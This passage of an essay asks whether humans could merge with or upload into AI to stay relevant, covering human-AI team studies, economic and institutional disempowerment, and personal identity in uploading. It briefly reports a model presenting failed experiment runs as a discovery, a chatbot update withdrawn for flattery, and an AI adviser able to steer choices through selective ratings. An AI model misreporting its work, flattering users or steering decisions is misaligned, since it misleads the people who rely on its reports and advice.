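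Delay also matters more in some kinds of work than in others. An architect's clients will not mind waiting five hours for a set of plans, but a company defending its network against an attack by AI agents may not have that long. Hiring more people would let a firm run more projects at once, but not finish any of them sooner.

People can avoid slowing the machine down by setting its goals in advance or checking a sample of its work afterwards. Amdahl's law then no longer limits the system's speed, because the machine never waits for a person. But if someone gives instructions at the start of the year and reads a report at the end, their role is much closer to a shareholder's than to that of half of a merged mind.

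Uploads that ran at machine speed would not cause the delay either. But they would still face Bostrom's problem, because their thinking would have to be as good as that of the specialised modules on sale.

### Chess teams

Chess is the best-known case in which people and computers together beat computers alone for a time. Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The following year, in León, Spain, he played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Teams with grandmasters took part, but two American amateurs running three ordinary computers won. In a 2010 New York Review of Books essay, Kasparov credited their skill at directing the machines. They knew when to make the programs look deeper into a position, and which program to trust when the programs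 gave different answers.

These teams were close to what Vinge had recommended in 1993, and they worked for some years. Then chess programs became so strong that the person had little left to correct. The advantage faded gradually. Good teams could still compete with programs playing alone in the early 2010s, but by the end of that decade there was little sign that a person added anything. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess within hours, without studying human games, and beat one of the strongest existing programs. Players in correspondence chess are still allowed to use computers, and nearly all the games in recent world championships have been draws, so it is hard to tell whether humans still contribute anything.

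So people remained useful in chess for between fifteen and twenty years after a machine first beat the world champion. They might remain useful for longer in other work, because chess has fixed rules and a program can learn what wins by playing millions of games against itself. A program that drafts laws or runs a hospital cannot practise that way. But AI is improving much faster now than chess programs did in the 2000s.

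### Experiments on human–AI teams

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone and how well the two did together. The researchers expressed the resulting 370 comparisons as effect sizes, which are roughly the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results vary.

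| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |

On average, people did better with AI than they did alone, but human–AI teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. The first result matters most for deciding whether to use an AI assistant, but the second matters for keeping pace with machines, because the competitor is a machine working alone. The gain on creative tasks was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although it differed clearly from the loss on decisions.

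In two tasks from one of the experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone only when the people were better than the AI. Asked to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. On photographs of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong moments. Telling people how confident the AI was, or giving them its explanation, made no significant difference.

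These numbers come from an unusual way of dividing the work. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, and only three experiments gave people and machines separate parts of the task. Malone told MIT Sloan that he still thinks some of the most important uses of AI combine people and computers. Most of the AI systems are also badly out of date. The effect of relative ability is probably more durable than the averages, and it is not encouraging for people who want to merge, because as AI improves, human involvement starts to hurt performance on tasks where it used to help.

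### Working with stronger models

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a 2025 randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, found an even larger loss. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when tested alone. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than a control group without them. Participants often left out details that the model needed, or failed to pick out the right answer when it gave one.

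The participants were not doctors, and newer models generate better questions. A merger might also fix this failure, since an implant could pass on symptoms that the user forgot to mention. But that would only bring the pair up to the level of the model alone. The pair could do better only if the person knew something that the model could not get another way.

Trained doctors do seem to know such things. Also in 2025, researchers compared more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI systems made from over 2,100 realistic case descriptions. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, mixed groups were significantly more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. Adding one AI model to a group of people improved the group's diagnoses, and so did adding people to a group of models.

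People who make different mistakes from a machine can improve its accuracy, but they help less as the machine improves. Suppose an AI and two doctors vote on a yes-or-no diagnosis, and each errs independently. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time and each doctor 80 percent, the majority is right 92.8 percent of the time, which is better than the AI alone. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, the majority is right only 95.7 percent of the time, so the doctors make things worse. Doctors can still help if they overrule the AI only when enough of them agree. For example, if four doctors can overrule it only unanimously, accuracy rises from 99 to about 99.25 percent. A hospital might pay four doctors for that gain, but most businesses would not.

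### What people still do better

Machines have not reached that stage in office work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered five areas, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

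In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the empty runs as an important discovery about the models' abilities.

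Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Two Claude models reached the contractor standard at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept to their first attempts and had trouble recognising which findings mattered. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. A machine with that bias would be bad at judging when to consult its human partner.

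Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tests new models, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the newest AI is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but falls well behind in some important areas. These gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. They also give people a place in the system, since a person can supply what the machine lacks.

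The gaps may not last. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month. Epoch has already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its own work. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with each task once a model meets the full standard. Epoch's staff are handing work to machines, as Bostrom imagined uploads doing, and for the same sensible reasons.

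### Comparative advantage

Economists' standard reply to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to contribute is that trade depends on comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less than others by doing it, so even someone who is worse at everything can have something to sell.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce either 100 designs or 200 safety checks, and a person can produce either one design or ten checks. The machine is far better at both, but in the time it takes to do one check, it could make half a design, while the person could make only a tenth of one. If the person spends an hour on ten checks, the machine saves three minutes and can make five more designs, whereas the person would have made only one in that hour. Both sides gain if the person receives more than one design but fewer than five in return.

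The reasoning is correct, but the wage may be too low to live on. If anyone can rent another copy of the machine for $2 an hour, the ten checks a person does in an hour cost ten cents by machine, so nobody will pay the person more than ten cents an hour. Comparative advantage supports high wages only while machine time is scarce, and a growing supply of chips makes it less scarce.

Horses had a comparative advantage too, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from roughly 26 million around the time of the First World War to about 3 million by 1960. Their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them, even though they could pull carts and ploughs as well as before.

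Trading with people also means explaining the job, waiting for the answer and checking it, and by Amdahl's law the waiting limits how much faster the whole job can get. Even where the trade is worthwhile, nobody has to merge to take part, since a person can sell ten safety checks to a machine as a separate supplier. If comparative advantage were enough to guarantee people a good living, there would be little case for brain implants as a means of survival.

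Owning property and being able to vote give people two protections that horses lacked. How well those protections would hold up if nobody needed human work depends on institutions.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any machine rebelling. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. Wages make up about 60 percent of American national income and consumer spending about 70 percent. A coffee shop, for example, needs customers with money, and most of them get that money by working.

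If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink, and people's spending has less influence on what the economy produces. Firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those that don't. Students and employers stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, so human ability may decline even before the machines are ready.

Governments would also change. A state that depends on taxes from its citizens' work, and needs them to staff its offices and army, has reason to educate them and listen to them. It would have much less reason to do so if its taxes came from AI companies. Those companies could also spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to protect human jobs. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. Ideologies that ruined their followers used to die out with them, but an ideology that machines could spread could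 survive without living followers.

The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of wealth and influence falls towards zero. It could also be the more severe absolute disempowerment, in which machines bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Aligning each AI system with its designer's wishes would not be enough to prevent either, because a company's perfectly obedient AI could still help it replace its staff.

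This is Bostrom's scenario applied to institutions instead of minds. Merging might not help, because a bank that doesn't need people doesn't need people with implants either, unless the implants make them better at the work than the machine alone.

The claim that institutions serve people because they depend on them is hard to test, since no state has ever been able to do without its people. Countries that rely on oil revenue come closest. Many are autocracies that depend little on taxing their citizens, as the theory would predict. But Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has remained one and saves much of the money in a public fund. Norway is not a full test, because Norwegians still do nearly all of the country's other work, but it suggests that people who have strong institutions before the money arrives have a better chance of keeping them.

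*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. But people would have a long time to respond. Workers who lost their jobs would still have votes for some years, and might use them to tax AI or slow it down. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic pressure would weaken politics before voters could act. They do not claim that this is certain, but they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

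### Whether good values can compete

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, agrees that people will eventually be uncompetitive at almost every kind of work. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (Carlsmith, 2025), he points out that people who expect lasting demand for human priests and poets are assuming that human customers can still pay. But he distinguishes between the work, the values that direct it, and what is valued. Parents who hire a guard for their children do none of the guarding, but the guard's work serves the parents' values. People might likewise own AI systems that fight wars and earn money on their behalf, and then spend that money as they like.

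In this picture, the human part survives as an owner, and the machine never has to wait for it. Carlsmith calls the picture weird and problematic in many ways. It requires machines that faithfully pursue their owners' aims, and people who had such machines would have little need to merge with them.

He then supposes that such machines exist and asks whether good values would still lose. In principle, someone who cared about human happiness could copy every tactic of a rival who cared only about making paper clips, and differ only in how they used what they won. Writers on AI call this the strategy-stealing assumption, and if it holds, good values are not a competitive disadvantage.

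Carlsmith thinks it may well be false. Some competitors, which he compares to locusts, might want only growth. They would burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which nobody who wanted the galaxy for something else would do. Decent people may also refuse to lie or exploit others, and they have to protect fragile human bodies, which uses resources and gives an enemy something to threaten.

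Enforceable agreements could end an ordinary arms race, but they would not stop a competitor that values growth for its own sake, because any deal to limit growth would leave it worse off. Others would have to prevent such competitors from arising or from becoming powerful.

In 2004, Bostrom proposed a single authority that could tax or forbid the most ruthless ways of competing and subsidise those that keep minds whole. He calls this a singleton, a world order with only one decision-maker at the highest level, which could be a democratic government, a dictatorship or a machine. It would have to exist before those who outsource parts of their minds grew too strong to govern.

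Such an authority could also become a tyranny, or freeze the world in a bad state. Carlsmith finds the prospect frightening but concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition. He is less sure than Bostrom that unchecked competition would leave a world without conscious beings, because power-seekers would still need to be highly intelligent, and perhaps any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. But he does not want to rely on that possibility.

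Kulveit and colleagues' argument also applies to the authority itself, which would need some reason to keep protecting people once it no longer needed them. A constitution might provide one, but only if people kept the means to enforce it.

More modest laws could require a human decision at certain points, as many countries already do in criminal trials. But it is easier to require a signature than attention, and an official who approved thousands of machine decisions a day would contribute almost nothing. Everyone subject to the law would also be tempted to break it. Suppose a human step makes up 5 percent of the work in a project. If machines work ten times as fast as people, letting them take over that step makes the project 1.45 times as fast. If they work a hundred times as fast, the gain is about sixfold, and at a thousand times it is 51-fold. A penalty that deters cheating today would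 therefore be too small once machines are much faster, and countries that want to protect the human step would find it easiest to agree on inspections while cheating still gains them little.

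## Whether anyone survives uploading or merging

The third condition is that the person who agreed to merge survives the procedure. A law might keep a human in the merged system, but it could not guarantee that this was the same person. An implant that leaves the brain intact raises little doubt about survival, but uploading raises a great deal because the original brain may no longer exist afterward.

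### How uploading would work

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three methods, none of which anyone can yet carry out on a human being.

In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain and examine it layer by layer. They record where the neurons and other relevant parts lie and how they connect, then load the results into a computer model that simulates the neurons' behaviour. The process destroys the brain before they switch the model on. Many people expect this to be the first uploading method that works.

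Non-destructive uploading would produce the same kind of model but leave the brain alive. It would probably need a scanner that could record individual neurons and their connections from outside the skull, and Chalmers saw no prospect of one soon. If it worked, the original person and the upload would both remember the same childhood.

In gradual uploading, tiny robots enter the brain and each attaches to one neuron. The robot learns how the neuron responds to signals and which neurons it connects to. Once the robot can imitate the neuron well enough, it takes over the neuron's work, perhaps by sending the processing to a computer by radio. The procedure then moves on to other neurons. The patient could stay awake throughout. To replace all 86 billion neurons in 100 months, the robots would have to average about 330 per second.

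### Whether the upload would be conscious

Someone deciding whether to upload needs to know whether the upload would be conscious and, if so, whether it would be them. Showing that it would be conscious does not show that it would be them. An exact molecular duplicate of a person would be conscious in the same way as the original, but killing the original would still be killing someone, even if the duplicate lived.

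Biological theorists hold that only living things can be conscious, in which case nobody survives as an upload. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He observes that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer really is a computer, and he thinks consciousness is like computing in this way.

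Chalmers imagines a gradual upload in which every artificial part responds to its inputs exactly as the original did. The patient would behave as before and still claim to be conscious. Their consciousness would have to vanish at a single step, fade over many steps, or remain throughout. If it vanished, replacing one tiny component would have ended it completely. If it faded, the patient might at some stage see only in black and white, but would still describe colours and believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both of these outcomes hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would remain.

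One objection to Chalmers's case against fading is that people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind after brain damage insist that they can see. But they also walk into furniture, whereas the patient Chalmers imagines would behave normally in every way. It is harder to believe that someone whose mind works perfectly could be so mistaken.

In *Could You Merge With AI?* (2020), the philosophers Cody Turner and Susan Schneider favor an experiment that Schneider devised, called the "chip test". Surgeons would replace tissue that supports consciousness with a chip, and researchers would look for signs, including the patient's own reports, that some part of the patient's experience had gone. If it had, that kind of chip would have failed. Finding no such signs would not prove that the chip supported consciousness, because a chip that copied the tissue's effects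 perfectly would make the patient report that all was well whether or not it was.

### Whether the upload would be the same person

Even if every upload is conscious, theories of personal identity give different verdicts on the three methods.

| What keeps a person in existence | Destructive uploading | Non-destructive uploading | Gradual uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living brain or body | Death | The original survives and the upload is someone else | Death at some point |
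| Memories, character and other psychological links | Survival | Both have a claim to be the person | Survival |
| Whatever later being continues the person most closely | Survival as the upload | Survival as the original | Survival |

Chalmers argues both sides of whether a person survives uploading, using himself, "Dave", as the patient. To make the pessimists' case, he supposes that a non-destructive upload leaves both BioDave, who has the original brain, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer.

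1. When BioDave remains, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when BioDave remains, he is not Dave when the procedure destroys the brain.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

Most people would let BioDave keep Dave's house and friends, presumably because they think he is Dave. Someone who believes that a person survives as their closest continuer can accept this and reject the second premise. But then Dave's survival depends on what happens to another body. If a technician forgot to destroy the brain, DigiDave would be someone else, even though nothing about DigiDave had changed. Schneider (2008) rules this out in *Future Minds*, because whether some other creature is alive cannot be essential to who a person is.

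An excerpt in Nautilus from Schneider's book *Artificial You* uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* to illustrate the problem. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. He looks forward to his new life, but after the scan he still has the tumour. The android also remembers being Jake, but that does not help the man who was scanned.

For the optimists, Chalmers supposes that surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work in the same way.

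1. For every month before the hundredth, the person at the end of the next month is the same person as at the end of this one.
2. If that is true of every month, the person after 100 months is Dave.
3. So Dave survives gradual uploading.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity: if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Anyone who denies the first premise must say that a 1 percent change can kill. Chalmers would then make the steps smaller until the critic had to say that replacing one neuron can kill, although people lose neurons all the time. He also argues that if Dave is conscious throughout and no replacement interrupts his consciousness, then one stream of consciousness runs from beginning to end, which he thinks is an extremely strong reason to say that Dave is still there.

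Next he shortens the process to hours, minutes and seconds. If Dave survives all of these, it is hard to see why an instantaneous replacement would kill him. But then he would survive destructive uploading, which contradicts the pessimists' conclusion, so at least one of the arguments must have a false premise.

The last step of the argument, from gradual to instant uploading, is the weakest. During a gradual replacement, old neurons and new circuits work together, and each stage of Dave's mind produces the next. In an instant upload, no part of the old brain works with any part of the new one. A person can therefore consistently accept gradual uploading and refuse the destructive kind. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before a destructive upload. People expect the destructive method to arrive first, which is a problem for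 anyone who needs to escape quickly.

### Why small steps might still end a person

Turner and Schneider imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package called "Merge", which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. They warn that a customer must not lose any "essential property", a feature without which that person would no longer exist. If having a particular living brain is essential, each step of Merge removes a little of that brain, until so little is left that the customer has died without anyone noticing.

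In 2008, Schneider used the gradual replacement of a patient's neurons to argue against patternism, the view, common among transhumanists, that a person is the pattern of information processing in their brain. The patient is clearly the same person when 1 percent of the neurons have been replaced, but she argues that replacing all of them makes the patient someone else, because the patient is then made of entirely new matter, like a copy that a machine has built on another planet. She concludes that patternism is deeply flawed, since no percentage in between could plausibly mark the change.

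But the same puzzle applies to the brain view. Turner and Schneider say that at some point too little brain would remain, and they cannot say where that point is either. The puzzle does show that small steps don't guarantee survival, just as a man who loses his hair one strand at a time eventually goes bald, although no single strand makes the difference.

A person could also disappear through changes to their psychology. Schneider cites a case from the philosopher Thomas Reid, who in 1785 imagined a boy whipped for robbing an orchard. The boy grows up to be an officer who remembers the whipping, and later a general who remembers being the officer but has forgotten the whipping. If a person is whoever remembers their experiences, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the boy is not the general, which is impossible. Philosophers who base identity on psychology usually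 reply that a chain of overlapping memories is enough to make the boy and the general the same person. But then someone could change slowly into a superintelligence that had nothing in common with them and still count as having survived.

Schneider thinks that wiping out a patient's childhood memories would clearly remove something essential, and that routine repair of ageing cells clearly would not. She is unsure about cases in between, such as erasing a bad relationship or adding a chip for working memory, and becoming superintelligent would probably involve many such changes. Her book *Artificial You* suggests adding a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time, which would rule out surviving a scan that sends the mind elsewhere. A review in The Philosophers' Magazine objects that this still draws no principled line between uploading and small, gradual enhancements.

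Turner and Schneider advise adding AI components that support intact brain tissue rather than replacing it. They also want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements disclose the dispute over identity, as drug companies disclose side effects. Their advice is sensible for anyone who thinks the brain view has a fair chance of being true. But if Chalmers is right that biological brains probably cannot match the machines in the long run, this safest way to merge is also one of the least likely to let humans keep up with them.

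### Parfit's answer

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people worry about identity because of a false belief about themselves. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, he imagines a teletransporter that records every cell in a traveller's body, destroys the body, and sends the information to another planet, where a machine builds an exact replica. He then imagines operations that replace between 1 and 99 percent of a person's cells with duplicates. Most people assume that in each case the person either definitely survives or definitely dies. If so, some exact percentage separates survival from death, and nobody could ever discover it, because everyone who woke up would believe they had survived.

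Parfit denies that there is any such percentage. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some people start one with the same name and rules. Someone who knows all this and still asks whether it is the same club is asking an "empty question", since only the choice of words remains open. Parfit thinks it is equally empty to ask whether a traveller survives having half their cells replaced. People resist this because they believe, mistakenly in Parfit's view, that their existence is a further fact beyond the physical and psychological connections between one day and the next.

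He also argues that identity is not what makes survival worth wanting. If surgeons moved half of his brain into another body and destroyed the other half, he thinks the resulting person would be him. If they transplanted both halves, two people would wake up, and he could not be identical to both. Yet his relation to each would be as good as in the single transplant, so the double transplant should not count as death. *The Indeterminacy of Identity* (Parfit 1993) states the general premise that what matters in survival, unlike identity, can hold between one person and more than one other.

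On this view, being teletransported is about as good as ordinary survival. Parfit also concluded that ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replaced by a replica. In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) describes a scanner that leaves him alive but about to die, while his replica promises to look after his children and finish his book. His theory implied that he had no reason to be concerned, which he admitted was hard to believe.

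Other philosophers are divided. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey in which 38 percent thought teletransportation was survival and 31 percent thought it was death. In 2020, about 1,000 philosophers answered a question about uploading, and 54 percent said it was death while 27 percent said it was survival. Some of the difference may come from doubts about whether computers can be conscious, since the replica in Parfit's teletransportation case has a biological brain.

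If Parfit is right, the third condition is easier to meet, because an upload with the right psychological connections is good enough whether or not it is the same person. Walker offers a compromise in *Personal Identity and Uploading*. He thinks an upload preserves the type of person someone is but loses the individual, or "token", just as a novel can outlast any one printed copy. He argues that saving the type might be worth losing the token. That might be true for someone who wants to leave a legacy, but Jake Sullivan had paid to survive as an individual.

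### Harder cases

Gradual replacement poses the biggest problem for the brain view when neurons are replaced one at a time. A defender can say that "alive" becomes vague partway through, as "bald" does when someone gradually loses hair, but must then accept that for months there may be no answer to whether Dave is alive. Parfit accepts this. Psychological theorists have no difficulty as long as the replacements work, because nothing they think survival depends on has changed.

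The psychological view does worse when technicians destroy Dave's brain and make two copies at once. Both copies remember his life equally well, but they cannot both be Dave, because one could die while the other lived. Closest-continuer theorists have to say that Dave is dead, because neither copy is closer to him than the other, but that he would have survived if one of the machines had broken down. It is hard to believe that he would die because the backup worked. The case is good evidence that people can get what they want from survival without remaining the same person. It is weaker evidence that Dave loses nothing, because the copies would have one marriage, one house and one job between them.

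A mind could become 1 percent biological in two ways. Surgeons might replace 99 percent of the brain, which the brain view would probably count as death and the psychological view as survival. Or they might leave the brain whole and attach artificial capacity 99 times as large, as in Kurzweil's plan for an extended cortex. Then even the brain view allows that the person is alive, though they may be a very small part of the resulting mind. Turner and Schneider caution that a large enough addition might still end someone's existence, depending on which of their properties are essential. The percentage alone therefore doesn't determine whether someone survives, and it also matters what the surgeons remove.

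Suppose an intact person takes every judgement from an AI. It decides what they believe, whom they marry and how they vote, and each answer feels to them like their own thought. This person survives on the brain view, and also on theories based on memory or continuous experience. Their survival is less clear on the narrative view, which says that people exist over time partly by making sense of their lives as a story. Turner and Schneider discuss wearable cameras that edit a user's days into such a story, and observe that the result would be biography instead of autobiography. They leave open whether that weakens the person or helps them, as a diary helps someone with a failing memory.

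On most theories, this person survives. But they no longer have any part in running their own life, so they fail the second condition, that the human part contributes. Whether their life still serves human aims depends entirely on the AI.

### Whether brains can be copied at all

All these cases assume that somebody can make a good enough copy of a brain. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson treats whether this is possible as a large unsolved question in science. He asks whether quantum mechanics limits how well an outsider could scan, copy and predict a brain without destroying it. One reason to suspect a limit is the no-cloning theorem, which shows that no device can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state.

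Aaronson considers the evidence overwhelming that the brain computes in an ordinary way. He does not think it is a quantum computer, because delicate quantum states would not last in anything so warm and wet. However, the effects of microscopic events might sometimes grow large enough to influence what a person does. If these events were merely random, an upload could imitate them with a random-number generator. Aaronson is interested in the possibility that nobody could even calculate reliable odds for them, in which case a scan would leave out something that helps determine what the person does.

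This would undermine Chalmers's argument, which assumes replacement parts that behave exactly like the originals. It would also undermine the pessimists' favourite example, since nobody could make a perfect duplicate of a living person. Physicists can transfer a quantum state, but only by destroying the original. If identity depended on such states, it might in principle be possible to move a person but not to copy them, though an ordinary digital computer could not receive the states.

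An imperfect copy might be enough for survival. People remain themselves after a night's sleep or a knock on the head, which change the brain far more than losing a quantum detail would. So Aaronson's doubt is a much bigger problem for perfect copies than for adequate ones, unless the missing details make someone a free agent or a particular person, and he claims only that this is possible.

Aaronson thinks it matters whether brains can be copied, because copying would turn philosophical puzzles into practical ones. If a machine sends a copy of a traveller to Mars, should someone shoot the original? If it sends a thousand copies and spares the original, should the traveller expect to wake up on Mars? He stresses that the awkwardness of these questions is not evidence that brains cannot be copied. He calls singularitarians the "scientific conservatives" on what physics allows in principle,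 because they merely follow the usual view of the brain to its conclusion.

### From persons to the species

If uploading does preserve the person, a few people could escape while humanity as a whole did not. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, makes this objection to Altman's hope for a merge. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, reports that Altman has signed up with the startup Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies. Torres argues that uploads would be "an entirely novel species" because they would have no bodies, would not age and could pass memories to one another. Torres also argues that the billionaires who owned the computers would never let most people join them.

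Another article from 2026, Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, puts the point as a contradiction: humanity would avoid extinction only by going extinct. This is a contradiction only if "humanity" means the biological species rather than the people now alive. If all eight billion people uploaded and survived, *Homo sapiens* would end without anyone dying. If eight million uploaded and everyone else died, a successor civilisation would exist, but 99.9 percent of people would not have escaped.

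Transhumanists can reply that descendants have never had to resemble their ancestors. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", predicted an existence "as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man" (quoted by Schneider). Few people regret being unlike Peking man, an early human who lived in China hundreds of thousands of years ago. Vinge similarly hoped that humans would become their own successors.

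The reply is a good answer to anyone who objects to a new species simply because it is new. But the people left behind might be glad that their successors were safe, and that would still not save them. If escape means that living people survive the explosion, successors count only if they are those same people.

Torres's claim that the rich would shut everyone else out is a guess about motives, and it conflicts with what transhumanists say they want. Their 1998 declaration, which Schneider reproduces, defends everyone's right to enhance themselves and supports the well-being of all sentient beings. But it contains no plan for paying for everyone, and the first uploads would be extremely expensive even if nobody tried to exclude the poor. Torres's prediction that uploads would merge into a single "hive mind" is also uncertain, because minds that can share memories may choose not to. If they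 did merge completely, the third condition could also fail for the few people who were uploaded.

### Incoherent routes and bad bargains

An escape route is incoherent for a person who would not survive it even if everything went to plan. Uploading fails in this way if the upload is not conscious. It also fails if the upload is conscious but is someone else, when the person wanted to survive personally. For a follower of Parfit, that conscious upload could still be a perfectly good escape, so whether it is incoherent depends on which theory of survival is true. Uploading everyone could not preserve *Homo sapiens* as a species, but it is a coherent way to save the people who belong to it.

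Other failures make a route a bad choice even if people survive it. An uploaded person might depend on a company for the electricity that keeps them running, or lose interest in everyone they used to love. *Weak transhumanism* argues that radical enhancement could make someone's earlier life seem so boring and irrelevant that it would "effectively kill off one's past selves". People outgrow their childhoods without dying, so it is better to count this as a serious loss than to take it literally, which would make enhancement incoherent. A route is also a bad choice if it leaves a person taking every judgement from a machine, or if it saves one group by abandoning everyone else.

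Since nobody knows which theory of personal identity is true, anyone offered an upload would have to gamble. Let *p* be the chance that they survive the upload and *q* the chance that they survive without it. If the two lives would be equally good, and they care only about their own survival, they should accept when *p* is greater than *q*. If *p* is 50 percent, a healthy person whose *q* is 90 percent should refuse, while a dying patient whose *q* is 5 percent should accept. During an intelligence explosion, *q* would depend mostly on how the machines treated people who had not uploaded. Asking earlier uploads whether they had survived would not improve anyone's estimate of *p*, because every accurate copy would say that it had.

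## Whether merging or enhancement solves the problem of machine goals

Even if people merged with machines in time, contributed something useful and survived the procedure, the combined system might still do things they would hate. The fourth condition is therefore that human aims govern the result. Some people think merging would meet this condition automatically. Strad, a technology worker who discussed the idea on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that if an AI were part of us, its objectives would be "intrinsically tied to ours", more strongly than if engineers had programmed them in. Merging would then solve alignment, so nobody would need to solve it beforehand. Strad is tentative about this, and also asks whether a connection to a superintelligence would give a person full control of it.

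Connecting an AI to a person would not by itself solve the problem of machine goals. Even part of a person's own body can act against their interests or intentions. A tumour grows at the patient's expense, and in alien hand syndrome, which some people develop after brain damage, one hand may undo the buttons that the other has just fastened. A merged AI would share a person's aims only if something made it do so, and what that would take depends on whether the AI is a tool, an adviser or an agent with goals of its own.

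### Merging as a substitute for alignment

Today's brain implants are tools with no goals of their own to align. When a patient moves a cursor by thinking, the patient's goals determine what happens.

This changes once the tool is powerful enough to help someone keep up with superintelligence. If people can supply only about ten bits per second, the tool must work out most of a long plan from a short command. Someone who tells it to double their company's profits is unlikely to add that it should not bribe inspectors or poison a river. Suppose a plan involves 100 decisions that the user never sees, and the tool makes each one the way the user would want 99 percent of the time. The chance that the user would approve of all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the tool would have to get 99.9 percent of the decisions right, or 99.999 percent if the plan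 had 10,000 decisions.

Following a person's wishes that closely, in situations the person never thought about, is alignment. The user could check each step instead, but then the machine would have to wait, and the user would fall behind rivals who did not check.

An adviser would supply only information and leave every decision to the person. It could still control those decisions, because people choose according to what they expect to happen. The person's ability to refuse therefore makes this arrangement look safer than it is. If a patient wants the best of ten treatments and can judge them only by the adviser's ratings, the adviser can make the patient choose any of the ten by rating it highest. The patient's values then no longer affect which treatment is chosen, even though they haven't changed.

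The adviser could steer people by choosing which facts to mention, without lying or having a hidden plan. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a chatbot update because it flattered users too much, a fault the company traced partly to training on users' approval.

People protect themselves against bad human advisers by getting a second opinion, checking the adviser's record and allowing for the adviser's interests. These precautions are harder to take when the advice feels like one's own idea. Kurzweil counts it as an advantage that thoughts from an artificial cortex would feel like a person's own. It would be an advantage if the adviser were honest, but a person with a dishonest adviser would not know there was anything to check. An AI adviser merged with a person's brain therefore has to be better aligned than one that gives its advice on a screen.

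The third possibility is an agent with its own goals. Advocates of merging can point out that the human brain already contains a clever part that serves a simpler one. Older structures beneath the cortex produce hunger, fear and affection, and much of what the cortex does serves these drives. A superintelligent layer might serve the whole brain in the same way, even if the brain did very little of the thinking.

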